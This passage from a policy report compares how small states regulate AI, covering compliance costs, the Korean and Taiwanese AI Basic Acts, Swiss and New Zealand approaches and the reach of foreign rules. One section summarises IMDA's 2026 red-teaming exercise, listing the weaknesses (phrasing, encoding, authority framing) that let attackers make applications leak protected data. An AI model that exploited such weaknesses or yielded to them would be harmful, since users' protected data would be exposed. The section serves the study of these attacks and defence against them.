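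4. **Agencies can revise guidance faster than parliaments can amend statutes.** IMDA revised its framework for AI agents within four months. However, a statute can state its duties briefly and leave the detail to decrees, which ministers can change without a new vote. Guidance is not always quick either, since Israel's privacy regulator still had not finished its April 2025 draft on AI by mid-2026. The premise survives in a weaker form: a decree can adjust how a duty works, but only the legislature can remove a duty that turns out to be a mistake.

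5. **Existing laws cover most harms.** The Swiss review largely supports this for liability, patents and crime. It found more serious gaps in transparency, risk assessment and oversight, which are problems in every sector. The office also surveyed 66 federal agencies, of which 41 replied. Most of those thought a purely sectoral approach insufficient, and 80% were open to an overarching one. These are the officials who would have to write the sectoral rules, so their doubts deserve some weight. A legislature can still fill the gaps by amending a few general laws, such as the data protection statute, but it then has to keep the amendments consistent with one another.

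The five premises give good reason to avoid duties that are unusual, heavy or hard to change. They give much less reason to avoid a statute that repeats duties exporters already have, and almost none to avoid one that binds only the government.

### What a home statute would cost

In an illustrative case, a firm that sells hiring software in its small home state, the EU, South Korea and the United States might pay $300,000 a year to comply with the rules in the EU, $60,000 in South Korea and $90,000 in the United States. It would pay this $450,000 whatever its own government does.

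A home statute adds only the work that the firm has not already done for another market:

extra cost = cost of the statute on its own × (1 − share that overlaps with foreign duties)

Suppose complying with the home statute from scratch would cost a firm 300. If the statute follows the EU's closely, 90% of the work might overlap with EU compliance, and the firm pays another 30 for local paperwork. If the statute is equally heavy but requires different tests and documents, perhaps only 40% overlaps, and the firm pays another 180. A lighter statute that also differs from the EU's might cost 100 from scratch and add 60 to the firm's existing compliance costs.

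| | No home statute | Aligned with the EU | Divergent and heavy | Divergent and light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost of the statute on its own** | 0 | 300 | 300 | 100 |
| **Overlap with EU duties** | None needed | 90% | 40% | 40% |
| **Extra cost to the exporter** | 0 | 30 | 180 | 60 |
| **Exporter's total in four markets** | 450 | 480 | 630 | 510 |
| **Total for a firm that sells only at home** | 0 | 300 | 300 | 100 |

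An exporter's compliance costs depend more on how much a domestic statute overlaps with EU law than on how demanding the statute is. The EU-aligned statute is three times as demanding as the light one but costs the exporter half as much, because work already done for the EU counts toward it. A firm that sells only at home has done no such work, so it pays the full cost of any statute. If a law is coming anyway, the exporter should ask for a copy of the EU's, while the home firm should ask for a light one written for the local market.

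A statute could cost the exporter less than having no statute if the EU accepted the home assessment. If this saved the firm 50 on testing and representation in the EU, its total cost under the aligned statute would fall from 480 to 430.

The Swiss Federal Office of Communications also thought that exporters already subject to the AI Act would probably face no additional costs if Switzerland copied the Act, though it gave no figures for individual firms. It could not estimate how many Swiss AI products are sold only in Switzerland, a number a government needs to judge what alignment would cost the whole economy. For a sense of the burden on firms selling those products, the office cites the EU's 2021 impact assessment, which put compliance at up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI, with another 2–5% for checking conformity.

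The example does not include the benefits of this spending. The exporter has already tested its software for the EU, so a home statute aligned with EU rules would change little about the product. The firm that sells only at home may be testing for discrimination for the first time. A statute therefore adds the most cost, and probably the most protection, for products that foreign rules do not cover.

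### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act is the closest Asian equivalent to the EU's law. The legislature approved it in December 2024 after the ruling and opposition parties agreed on it, according to MLex's *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026). The Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Yoo (2026) reports that it made South Korea the second jurisdiction, after the EU, with a comprehensive AI regime.

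Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* divides the law into three tracks. Companies have transparency duties for generative AI and for "high-impact" AI, which includes systems used in hiring and lending. Developers of frontier models have safety duties. The third track contains broader governance duties. A system that is both highly capable and high-impact must meet both sets of requirements, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

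South Korea identifies its most advanced models by technical measures such as the computing power used in training, so the safety duties should apply to only a few. The EU uses a similar measure for its largest general-purpose models, although the Daily Star's *South Korea rolls out new law to regulate AI* presents this as a difference from Europe. The penalties differ more clearly. South Korea can fine a company up to 30 million won (about $20,400) for failing to label AI-generated content, while the EU's maximum fine for a large company that breaches its high-risk duties is at least €15 million. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), South Korea can also fine companies that refuse inspections, disobey corrective orders or fail to appoint a required local representative.

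For now the government is barely using these powers. According to Chambers, it promised a grace period of at least one year, during which it would investigate and fine companies only in exceptional cases. Ordinary enforcement therefore cannot start before late January 2027. An IAPP analysis written before the Act took effect argued that the government had used its enforcement decree to delay the law's consequences and narrow its scope. It quoted official documents that described the grace period as having an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". It also cited the renaming of the main oversight body, from the National AI Committee to the National AI Strategy Committee, as a sign that growth had displaced oversight.

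The official reasons for the Act are as much about industry as about safety. The government wants to improve national competitiveness and build public trust, and the science ministry has put growth ahead of punishing companies, according to Chambers. CoinGeek, citing The Korea Herald, quotes an official who conceded the law was imperfect: "It passed because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going." The ministry planned for a task force to start considering revisions in February 2026, within weeks of the Act taking effect.

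South Korea's horizontal AI statute weakens the claim that such laws are too costly for technology exporters. It does not yet show that they protect people, because companies have so far faced little risk of punishment for breaking it. South Korea is also a larger market than the three soft-law states, with about 50 million people and strong technology companies of its own, so foreign developers have more reason to adapt to its rules.

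### Taiwan's AI Basic Act

Taiwan's statute is much closer to soft law. The legislature passed the Artificial Intelligence Basic Act on 23 December 2025, and it took effect on 14 January 2026. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Artificial Intelligence Basic Act* has only 20 articles. It lists seven principles for the government, including privacy, transparency and accountability, and provides for budgets, subsidies, tax incentives and sandboxes for the AI industry.

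Li and Hsiung, in *AI Watch*, conclude that the Act imposes no obligations on the private sector, but Law.asia's *AI Basic Act* reports that high-risk applications must carry warnings. Both can be true if the warning requirement depends on further rules from sector regulators. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the ministry has issued a first version of a risk classification framework under the Act to help those regulators identify and manage risks in their own fields.

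The stated aims of Taiwan's AI Basic Act are human-centred research, industrial growth, fundamental rights, cultural values and international competitiveness, according to TIPLO's *Taiwan’s AI Basic Act clears legislature* (2026). Taiwan could also learn from South Korea, where Chiang and Chan's *Lessons from South Korea as Taiwan prepares AI basic law* (August 2025) reported disputes over the law's definitions and which companies it covered. Industry observers wanted Taiwan to promote its industry and avoid excessive duties on business, and its legislature broadly did so.

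Taiwan's Act resembles Israel's 2023 policy in substance. Both combine general principles with sector regulators and a central body to coordinate them. They differ mainly in legal status. Israel's principles lacked even cabinet approval at the time of the 2024 audit, whereas Taiwan's law, according to Baker McKenzie, names the National Science and Technology Council as the lead authority and requires the cabinet to set up a national strategy committee. The cabinet announced the committee in May 2026 (Taipei Times, 2026).

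The cost argument is very weak against a law like Taiwan's AI Basic Act, because companies have little to comply with. Israel could put its AI principles into a similar statute without burdening exporters. Stanford FSI's *Taiwan’s AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia* recommends the approach more widely. But a job applicant whom a hiring tool treats unfairly would gain nothing from such an act until a sector regulator wrote a rule that covered her case.

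### Switzerland's middle course

Switzerland's government considered an EU-style AI law in detail and turned it down. The communications office's 2025 overview described three approaches: continuing with sectoral changes only, joining the Council of Europe's AI convention and amending Swiss law to fit it, or joining the convention and also regulating AI products as the EU does.

On 12 February 2025, the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, decided to join the convention. It wants any legal changes to be as sector-specific as possible, with general rules only in areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. Its official aims are to strengthen Switzerland as a place for innovation, protect fundamental rights and increase public trust in AI.

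Progress has been slow. According to the communications office's October 2026 update, the government plans to consult on a draft act in spring 2027, more than two years after the decision. The draft will cover transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. Parliament must then approve it, and opponents can demand a referendum on joining the convention. The office has meanwhile published a toolkit that helps associations and companies write their own codes of conduct.

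Swiss business broadly supports the decision. The country's main business federation, economiesuisse, welcomed the plan to keep the existing legal framework and adjust it only where needed in *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat* (2025). Gabriel Meier, quoted by Swissinfo, argued for a cross-sector law closely aligned with the EU's instead of minimal amendments to separate laws. The government has not moved in that direction. In July 2026, Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for communications, said that international governance of AI was welcome if it was "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026).

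Switzerland accepts several premises of the argument against a domestic AI statute, including its small market and the cost of diverging from the EU. It still decided to write binding rules because it concluded that voluntary measures would leave gaps.

### New Zealand's reliance on existing law

New Zealand's approach is closest to that of the three soft-law states. Its national AI strategy of July 2025 rejected a standalone AI law in favour of light-touch regulation under existing privacy, consumer protection and human rights statutes. The government worried mainly that businesses were adopting AI too slowly, partly because they were unsure of the rules, so it published voluntary guidance for them alongside the strategy.

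The country does make binding rules for particular technologies. In 2025 the Privacy Commissioner issued a code on biometric processing, which covers uses such as facial recognition in shops. The code has legal force under the Privacy Act, so the Commissioner could regulate one risky use of AI without new legislation.

The argument about exporters applies less to New Zealand. It sells far more food than software, and many of its companies use AI that others developed abroad. Few of them already comply with the EU AI Act as vendors. The case for its approach depends more on its market being small and its existing laws being adequate.

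### What the Council of Europe convention demands

The convention that Switzerland plans to join is the first international treaty on AI that binds its parties. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted it in May 2024 after negotiations among 57 countries. It requires governments to ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their life cycle. Each party must:

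- apply principles such as transparency, accountability, equality and privacy;
- give people legal remedies and procedural safeguards;
- have a system for assessing and managing the risks and effects of AI;
- set up effective oversight of whether the convention is working;
- consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban.

These obligations apply directly to public authorities. For private companies, each party must address the risks in a way that fits the convention's purpose, and declare how it will do so. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records that the EU will do this through the AI Act. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, while Ukraine promises only "other appropriate measures". The convention excludes national defence and most research, and lets states decide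 whether to apply it to national security.

By late October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, including Israel, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Switzerland. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, and at least three of the five must be member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so the convention still needs four ratifications, at least three of them from member states.

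Singapore, the UAE, South Korea, Taiwan and New Zealand have not signed the convention. That is little evidence of their views so far, because none of them took part in the negotiations. Countries from other parts of the world can apply to join once the convention is in force.

Israel signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on the day it opened for signature in September 2024, but signing does not oblige it to change its laws. If Israel ratified, it could comply through legislation, administrative measures or other means. The Swiss analysis of the convention found that Swiss law needed changes on transparency, risk assessment and oversight, and that self-regulation by companies would not be enough without some action by the state. This suggests that Israel could not comply through purely voluntary measures either.

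Israeli law differs from Swiss law, so it may not have the same gaps. For example, the Supreme Court's Ramat Gan ruling already limits how public authorities use automated systems. But the 2023 policy is non-binding and concerns the private sector, so it could not by itself provide remedies or oversight of public bodies. Ratifying the convention would probably push Israel towards some binding rules, mainly for government, but would not require a horizontal AI statute. The pressure remains weak while the convention is not in force and Israel has not ratified it.

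### Other explanations for the choice

Competition for investment may be one reason governments avoid an AI statute, though they do not give it in policy papers. It better explains why duties on companies tend to be light than why a state has no statute. Singapore and the UAE both want foreign technology companies to open offices there, and each has an agency that both sets AI rules and promotes the industry. A heavy statute might send those companies elsewhere. However, South Korea and Taiwan also compete for investment, and both passed acts that include support for industry. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* describes the Korean framework as combining industrial promotion with baseline duties. The DIFC also competes for foreign firms, yet it adopted a binding rule on autonomous systems and advertised it.

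Companies may also have persuaded governments not to legislate. The clearest public evidence comes from Switzerland. *KI in der Schweiz* (2026), by the business federation economiesuisse, rejects AI-specific legislation, especially on the EU model, and calls for only selective changes to existing laws. The government's choice is close to that position, but the similarity does not show whether either side persuaded the other. The communications office also found no uniform view among businesses. Many wanted to wait and see how EU countries applied the AI Act, and to avoid a "Swiss finish", meaning Swiss rules that differ from the EU's or go further.

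In Singapore, companies commented on IMDA's framework for AI agents, and banks helped write MAS's toolkit, so industry has a say in guidance. This does not show that industry prevented a statute, and the ministry gives a different reason in its stated test for when to legislate.

Limited capacity to pass laws is a poor explanation for why Singapore and the UAE have no AI statute. Singapore's government has a large parliamentary majority and quickly passed a ban on election deepfakes. The UAE can issue a federal decree-law without a long public debate, as it did for government use of AI. The explanation fits Israel somewhat better, since several AI bills there had not become law by mid-2026, but the Knesset passed a major reform of the privacy law in 2024.

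A more plausible explanation is that these states have too few people to run a statute. Israel's AI coordination centre needed more expert staff, and the UAE's Data Office never became fully operational. A demanding AI law passed in either country might go largely unenforced, as the UAE's data protection law has. South Korea responded to this problem by creating new bodies under its Act, including an AI policy centre and a safety institute, while delaying enforcement.

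Informal guidance also carries more weight in some political systems than in others, so Singapore and the UAE need a statute less than a government that can influence companies only through the courts. One party has governed Singapore since independence, and companies there deal repeatedly with the same few agencies for licences, grants and permits. A company that ignores IMDA's advice breaks no law but may not want to justify that decision when it next applies to an agency. In the UAE, the state owns or funds the largest AI developers and can instruct them directly.

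Informal steering of companies by officials cannot be the whole explanation, because South Korea also has a long tradition of it and passed a statute anyway. This explanation fits Israel worst, because an Israeli software vendor outside a licensed sector has little reason to fear a regulator's displeasure. The argument about exporters explains more in Israel's case, as does the fact that its parliament has not agreed on any of the AI bills before it.

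## Does voluntary guidance change what companies do?

Informal pressure may lead companies to follow voluntary guidance, but this needs evidence. The weakest evidence is a count of the companies that use a framework or tool. A change in practice is stronger evidence, such as a company testing a hiring tool for bias for the first time. A fall in harm, such as fewer good applicants rejected because of their sex, would be stronger still. But companies might have improved anyway, so a full answer also needs a comparison with similar companies under binding rules.

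Singapore has figures on uptake and accounts of how some companies test their products, but its main exercises did not measure harm. The evidence on Israel and the UAE is more indirect. It is too early to compare voluntary guidance with binding rules for hiring software, because the EU's duties have not yet taken effect and South Korea has largely suspended fines.

### Who uses AI Verify

Most of the figures for AI Verify, Singapore's toolkit for checking AI systems, measure interest rather than use. When IMDA made the toolkit open source in 2023, The Edge Singapore reported that the pilot version had attracted interest from more than 50 companies, including IBM, Dell and UBS. The new AI Verify Foundation had over 60 general members, and later had 200 member organisations, according to its *What's next?*. Membership doesn't show how many companies use the toolkit, because members don't have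 to test anything and companies can download it for free without reporting that they have.

In November 2023 an MP asked how the government would get companies that depend on AI, such as online platforms, to join. The ministry, then called the Ministry of Communications and Information, set no target in its reply but named X0PA, the recruitment software company discussed earlier, as an early adopter (MCI 2023). A company that sells hiring software has a commercial reason to show employers that its product is fair, so X0PA's early adoption is weak evidence of what companies with less to gain will do.

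### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

The best evidence of what companies do comes from a pilot that IMDA and the foundation launched in February 2025. They brought together 16 specialist testing firms and 17 organisations that used or sold generative AI applications. About half of the 33 were based in Singapore. An outside firm had to test the whole application, because a sound language model can still give wrong answers when a company connects it to poor data.

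Each organisation in the pilot chose the risks that mattered most to it. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) lists inaccurate or unreliable output as a risk for 15 applications and unfair bias for only five. One of the five was MIND Interview, a tool that screens job candidates. Its testers used impact ratios, which compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. At Changi Airport, testers measured how often a chatbot refused questions it should have answered.

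According to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, most testers used only a few hundred test cases, and many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work in total. Confidentiality sometimes kept testers from seeing relevant data or even the application itself. A few hundred cases can reveal common faults but easily miss rare ones. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one conversation in a thousand, 300 randomly chosen tests will miss the problem about three times in four.

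The pilot showed that some companies will let outsiders test products already in use, at least when the companies choose what to test. It could not show whether the products became safer. IMDA and the foundation wanted to learn how companies approached testing, so they did not seek access to the results and had no failure rates to compare before and after. The participants were also volunteers, who were probably already more careful than most companies.

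The pilot has since become the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The pilot accounted for 17 of these and the latest group for 13, so growth has been slow. Three of the pilot's organisations (NCS, Fourtitude and Changi General Hospital) returned for the latest round, presumably because they found the first one useful. Their return also means the sandbox has reached fewer organisations than the number of applications suggests.

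### The 2026 red-teaming challenge

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. IMDA held its first regional exercise in November 2024, when 54 experts from nine Asian countries looked for biased stereotypes in language models (IMDA, *Red Teaming Challenge*, 2025). The second took place in January 2026 and tested whether applications would leak protected information. More than 80 experts from 14 countries attacked seven simulated applications in English. They also attacked the same seven in a language of their region, either during the exercise or beforehand. The applications ran on two openly available models.

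IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) groups the attacks by the weakness they exploited and gives the share of attempts that succeeded:

| Weakness | English | Regional languages (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to recognise the same intent in different languages or phrasings | 48% | 59% |
| Sensitivity to how the text is written or encoded | 22% | 53% |
| Deference to authority and social norms | 38% | 26% |
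| Putting the user's framing ahead of safety instructions | 46% | 47% |

The largest gap was in sensitivity to how text is written, where attacks succeeded more than twice as often in regional languages as in English. Attacks based on authority and social norms worked better in English. Even the English results were poor. In one category, 48% of attempts succeeded, though IMDA describes the English applications there as effective at recognising intent.

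These figures support IMDA's advice to test an application separately in each language. They do not show how often real products leak data, because the organisers built the applications for the contest and gave some of them deliberate flaws. The same people also attacked the same seven applications in both languages, so practice in one may have helped them in the other. The exercise did not examine any company's conduct, so it cannot show whether companies follow the advice.

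### Israel and the UAE

Israel's 2023 policy is addressed mainly to regulators, so its effect on companies depends first on whether regulators act on it. The State Comptroller's 2024 audit examined the government's performance rather than companies' behaviour. Even a clear change in company practice would be hard to attribute to the policy. If an Israeli employer now tells applicants that software ranks them, the privacy law, which carries fines, is the more likely cause.

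The lack of enforcement that White & Case reported in the UAE could mean that companies behaved well or that regulators were not looking. There is better evidence on what one large developer, Abu Dhabi's G42, has promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria. G42 came third with 24%, behind Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%) and above the median of 18%. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped G42 write its policy, so its ranking warrants some caution. The scores also do not measure whether companies follow their policies.

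### Voluntary pledges in the United States

American researchers have gone further in checking companies against their promises. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the White House on matters such as outside testing, security and the labelling of AI-generated content. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two of the researchers independently scored each company, using only what it had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

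The 16 companies scored 53.3% on average, or 16 of the 30 indicators. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, came last with 13.3%. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps them market the models. Eleven scored zero on protecting model weights, the learned values that a thief would need to copy a model. The highest average was 92.2%, for labelling audio and images, but it is inflated because companies that did not make such models usually received the points automatically.

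A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company with good but secret security could score badly. A high score does not show that the pledge changed anything, because the company may have been doing the same things before it signed. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report what they have done within, say, six months of making a commitment, partly so that outsiders can tell whether the companies changed course.

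In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of AI developers' safety policies and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The developers' own accounts of their revisions did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes, and did not mention 30% even vaguely. An AI system did the first round of coding and no second person coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern.

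The study also shows that a binding law has affected what at least one company promises in writing. California requires large developers to publish and justify material changes to their safety policies within 30 days, and Zhu found that Anthropic's compliance document repeats this duty almost word for word. This does not show that the law has changed how Anthropic builds models.

### Do the American results apply to small-state firms?

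The American averages are a poor predictor of how a software company in Singapore or Tel Aviv would score. In the White House study, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Most firms in small states are more like the other ten, which include business software companies such as Salesforce. They tend to have fewer safety staff than Forum members and attract less attention from journalists and researchers.

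But some of the ten scored badly because the commitments did not suit them. A company that builds a hiring tool on another developer's model may have no model weights to protect. Singapore wrote its guidance partly for such companies, so they may find it easier to follow than the White House commitments.

Singapore's guidance is also harder to evaluate because IMDA's frameworks have no list of signatories. Researchers could check each White House signatory against its promise, but they cannot do this for companies that never promised to follow IMDA's frameworks. The American finding most likely to apply is that companies do best on commitments that also help them sell products and worse on those that are costly or hard for outsiders to see.

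### Critics and defenders

Critics of voluntary guidance argue that companies volunteer for what they already do. The evidence fits this view, since every White House signatory reported its models' capabilities and the companies in Singapore's pilot chose their own tests. But it does not prove it, because nobody measured what the companies did beforehand. A company in the pilot, for example, might well have known that its chatbot needed testing but not how to test it until the company was matched with a specialist.

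The critics also object that victims gain no remedy. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) points out that Singapore's frameworks create neither penalties nor a general right of redress. In 2023 the MP who asked about AI Verify also asked for a channel where consumers could report irresponsible uses of AI. MCI directed consumers to existing bodies, such as the Ministry of Manpower for discrimination in hiring and the Monetary Authority for problems with banks. A rejected job applicant can therefore complain about discrimination, but not solely because an employer ignored IMDA's advice.

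Guidance could still help a claimant if a court treated it as evidence of reasonable care, as Marchant suggests. In August 2026 an MP asked what standard of care applies to companies that deploy AI agents. MDDI replied with the framework's advice on oversight and accountability but did not say what a court would require. Until a court or Parliament settles this, the objection about remedies stands.

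Defenders make the more modest claim that guidance builds the skills any later law would need. An inspector cannot enforce a duty to test for bias if few people know how to run the test. According to *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), published by EDB, the country's investment promotion agency, the AI Verify Foundation considers technical testing services scarce. In May 2026 it announced a scheme to accredit testing firms, due to start by the third quarter. Pilot participants had asked for accreditation and for standards that would lead two testers of the same system to the same result. The guidance has had a visible effect here, mainly on companies that test AI.

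Defenders also share MDDI's view that voluntary measures can serve as a trial for later rules. People interviewed for Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* said much the same of the American pledges. Singapore's pilot gives this argument some support. Testers rarely found ready-made benchmarks useful, except for checking public-facing applications for harmful content. A law requiring every company to pass one standard benchmark would therefore have missed many of the errors that worried companies most.

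IMDA learned more from the pilot about how to test than about what result is good enough. MDDI's criteria for regulating require it to judge whether existing measures work. To do that, it would need to know how often tested products fail and whether companies fix them, but IMDA chose not to collect those results in the pilot.

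## How do exporting firms deal with conflicting foreign AI rules?

A software company in Tel Aviv or Singapore can ignore most of its own government's AI guidance without penalty, but it must obey binding rules in the countries where it sells. The EU, South Korea, China and several American states apply AI or data laws to companies based elsewhere. Whether these laws apply usually depends on where the customers or affected people are, so a company cannot avoid them by keeping its staff and servers at home.

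### How EU law applies outside the EU

Article 2 of the EU AI Act applies to any company that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also applies to foreign companies whose systems' output is used in the EU, even if nobody there bought the system.

A Singapore vendor that sells a hiring tool to an employer in Berlin is clearly covered by the EU's AI Act. The Act may also apply if the vendor sells the tool to a Singapore employer that uses it to rank applicants for a job in its Berlin office. The vendor has made no sale in the EU and might not know about the Berlin job, but the Berlin office uses the ranking. A recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to output that is "intended to be used" in the EU, which would protect a vendor that never expected European use. The article itself omits the word "intended", and the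 EU's Court of Justice has not yet settled the point. Until it does, a careful vendor can state in its contracts where customers may use the tool.

In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) interprets the market test broadly for general-purpose models. A model is on the EU market if people there can download it, reach it through a cloud service or use an app that contains it. Internal use also counts if it is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

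A foreign provider of a high-risk system or a general-purpose model must first appoint an authorised representative in the EU, who keeps the required documents and answers the authorities. The European Commission's *General FAQ* exempts free and open-source models from this duty unless they pose systemic risk.

The EU has begun to check whether model providers comply with the AI Act. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's powers over them took effect on 2 August 2026 and include restricting access to a model and fining its provider up to €15 million or 3% of global turnover. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and expected providers to have prepared their documentation and appointed a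 representative. Mätzler's firm sells this kind of representation, so he has a commercial interest in stressing the duty to appoint a representative, but the Act does impose it.

Most other duties start later. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the delay to the high-risk rules first among eight changes companies should prioritise. The dates below come from the European Union's amending regulation and, for general-purpose models, the Commission's FAQ.

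| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| **2 August 2025** | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| **2 August 2026** | Enforcement of those duties |
| **2 December 2026** | The new bans on sexual deepfake and child abuse systems, and the end of a grace period for older generative systems to mark their output |
| **2 August 2027** | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
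| **2 December 2027** | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring |
| **2 August 2028** | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

A hiring tool that is on sale in the EU on 2 December 2027 will be exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. One lawful sale before the deadline also exempts later copies of the same model. This gives vendors a reason to launch early, but the exemption may not last because software companies update their products often. For example, a vendor that replaced the language model inside its tool might well lose the exemption.

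### South Korea, China and the American states

Cooley explains that South Korea's AI Basic Act applies to foreign AI systems that affect users or the market there. The employment law firm Littler warns that this may include central hiring software that a multinational runs abroad but uses on Korean applicants.

Larger foreign companies without an office in South Korea must appoint a local representative. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, lists three alternative thresholds:

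- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million);
- at least one million daily users in South Korea on average over three months.

OpenAI and Google must appoint local representatives, according to *The Asia Business Daily*. The IAPP analysis argues that the thresholds for this requirement spare all but the largest technology companies. That is true of the thresholds for total revenue and users, but the $6.6 million threshold for AI sales is low for a company that sells only AI. If the government counts worldwide sales, a successful Israeli vendor of hiring software could easily need a representative.

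China regulates generative AI more closely than other software. Providers must register services that could shape public opinion, label AI-generated content, and keep their systems from producing prohibited material, including anything that endangers national interests, according to Chee. Providers also need people's consent to train models on their personal information. China's privacy law covers some foreign companies that handle data about people in China, and regulators can have a foreign generative AI service blocked if it breaks the rules.

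The United States has no general AI statute, so foreign companies have to follow the laws of each state, which can change quickly. In 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state act on high-risk AI, then repealed and replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new act covers automated technology that materially influences "consequential decisions" about consumers. The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it. The state's attorney general must adopt rules on disclosure by then, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*.

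Colorado's replacement act drops much of the risk management that the 2024 act required and concentrates on notice, record-keeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. Companies that prepared early for the 2024 act did some work that Colorado no longer requires. The privacy group EPIC objects that the replacement exempts many industries and that only the attorney general can enforce it.

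### When rules add up, differ or collide

Companies often describe foreign rules as conflicting when they could comply with all of them. For example, a vendor that needs one representative in the EU and another in South Korea can appoint both, but must pay for two. Such additional requirements mainly raise costs, which burdens small companies most because they spread those costs over fewer sales.

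Rules that differ in form cause more technical work, since evidence for one may not satisfy another. Syed Ahmed of the Indian technology company Infosys gave transparency as an example at a UN meeting in July 2026, recorded in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. He said that an ISO standard treats transparency as explaining how a model works, while the EU AI Act also expects evidence such as system logs. A firm that has to meet both needs to prepare the explanation and the logs separately.

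The EU and South Korea also set different thresholds for the most advanced models, based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU presumes that a model may pose systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, while Cooley reports that South Korea's safety duties start at 10²⁶. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations therefore exceeds the EU's threshold but not South Korea's. Its developer can comply with both laws by doing the extra work the EU requires.

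In a few cases, obeying one foreign rule can mean breaking another. Chinese law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval, while the EU AI Act lets authorities demand access to the training data of a high-risk system. A vendor that trained its hiring tool on CVs stored in China could therefore face an EU demand that it cannot lawfully meet without Chinese approval.

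No vendor of hiring software has yet had to choose between these conflicting rules, because the EU's high-risk duties have not started. Accounting firms have faced a similar choice. From 2012, the US securities regulator pursued the Chinese affiliates of the largest accounting firms for refusing to hand over audit papers. The affiliates said Chinese law forbade them from doing so. Four of them settled in 2015 for $500,000 each.

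Exporting firms can sometimes obey two laws that appear to conflict. To test a hiring tool for racial bias, a vendor needs to know or estimate applicants' race, but EU law generally restricts the use of such data. The 2026 amendments widen an exception for bias testing. The vendor may use the data only if other data, such as synthetic CVs, would not work. It must delete the data afterwards and may not let other parties access them. New York City, by contrast, requires an independent auditor to check hiring tools for racial and sex bias. The vendor can obey both laws by having the auditor test American data and running the European test itself, although this means doing the work twice.

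Direct conflicts between countries' AI rules are probably rare, although nobody has a reliable count. Most AI rules set a minimum, such as a test or a notice, and a company can meet several minimums by doing more. Rules conflict only when one requires what another forbids, which mostly happens where governments claim control over data, speech or national security. Even when a single product cannot satisfy both rules, the company may be able to comply by offering two versions, such as a chatbot that discusses a political topic in Europe and another that refuses to discuss it in China.

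Governments that have compared their frameworks line by line also report more agreement than difference. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to Japan's government, told the UN meeting that Japan was working particularly with Singapore to compare the G7's code for advanced AI with a framework from ASEAN, the group of Southeast Asian states. They found some gaps but many more common points. Both frameworks are voluntary, however, so the comparison is weak evidence that binding rules on data or content also agree.

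### One hiring tool in four markets

Suppose an Israeli or Singaporean vendor with $10 million in annual AI revenue sells its hiring tool in the EU, Colorado, South Korea and China. The tool scores CVs and ranks applicants, and a recruiter makes the final decision. In the table, we assume that hiring counts as a "consequential decision" in Colorado, as it did under the 2024 act.

| | EU | Colorado | South Korea | China |
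|---|---|---|---|---|
| **How the law treats the tool** | High-risk AI | Automated decision-making technology | High-impact AI | Automated decision-making under privacy law |
| **Main work for the vendor** | Risk management, data checks, logs, documentation, design for human oversight, a self-assessment and registration in an EU database | Documentation and records | Risk management, explanations, human oversight and records | A legal basis for using CVs, consent for training on them, and fair results |
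| **What applicants can expect** | Notice, and an explanation of the tool's role on request | Notice, and in some cases correction of data and human review | Notice that the employer uses AI | An explanation, and the right to refuse a fully automated decision |
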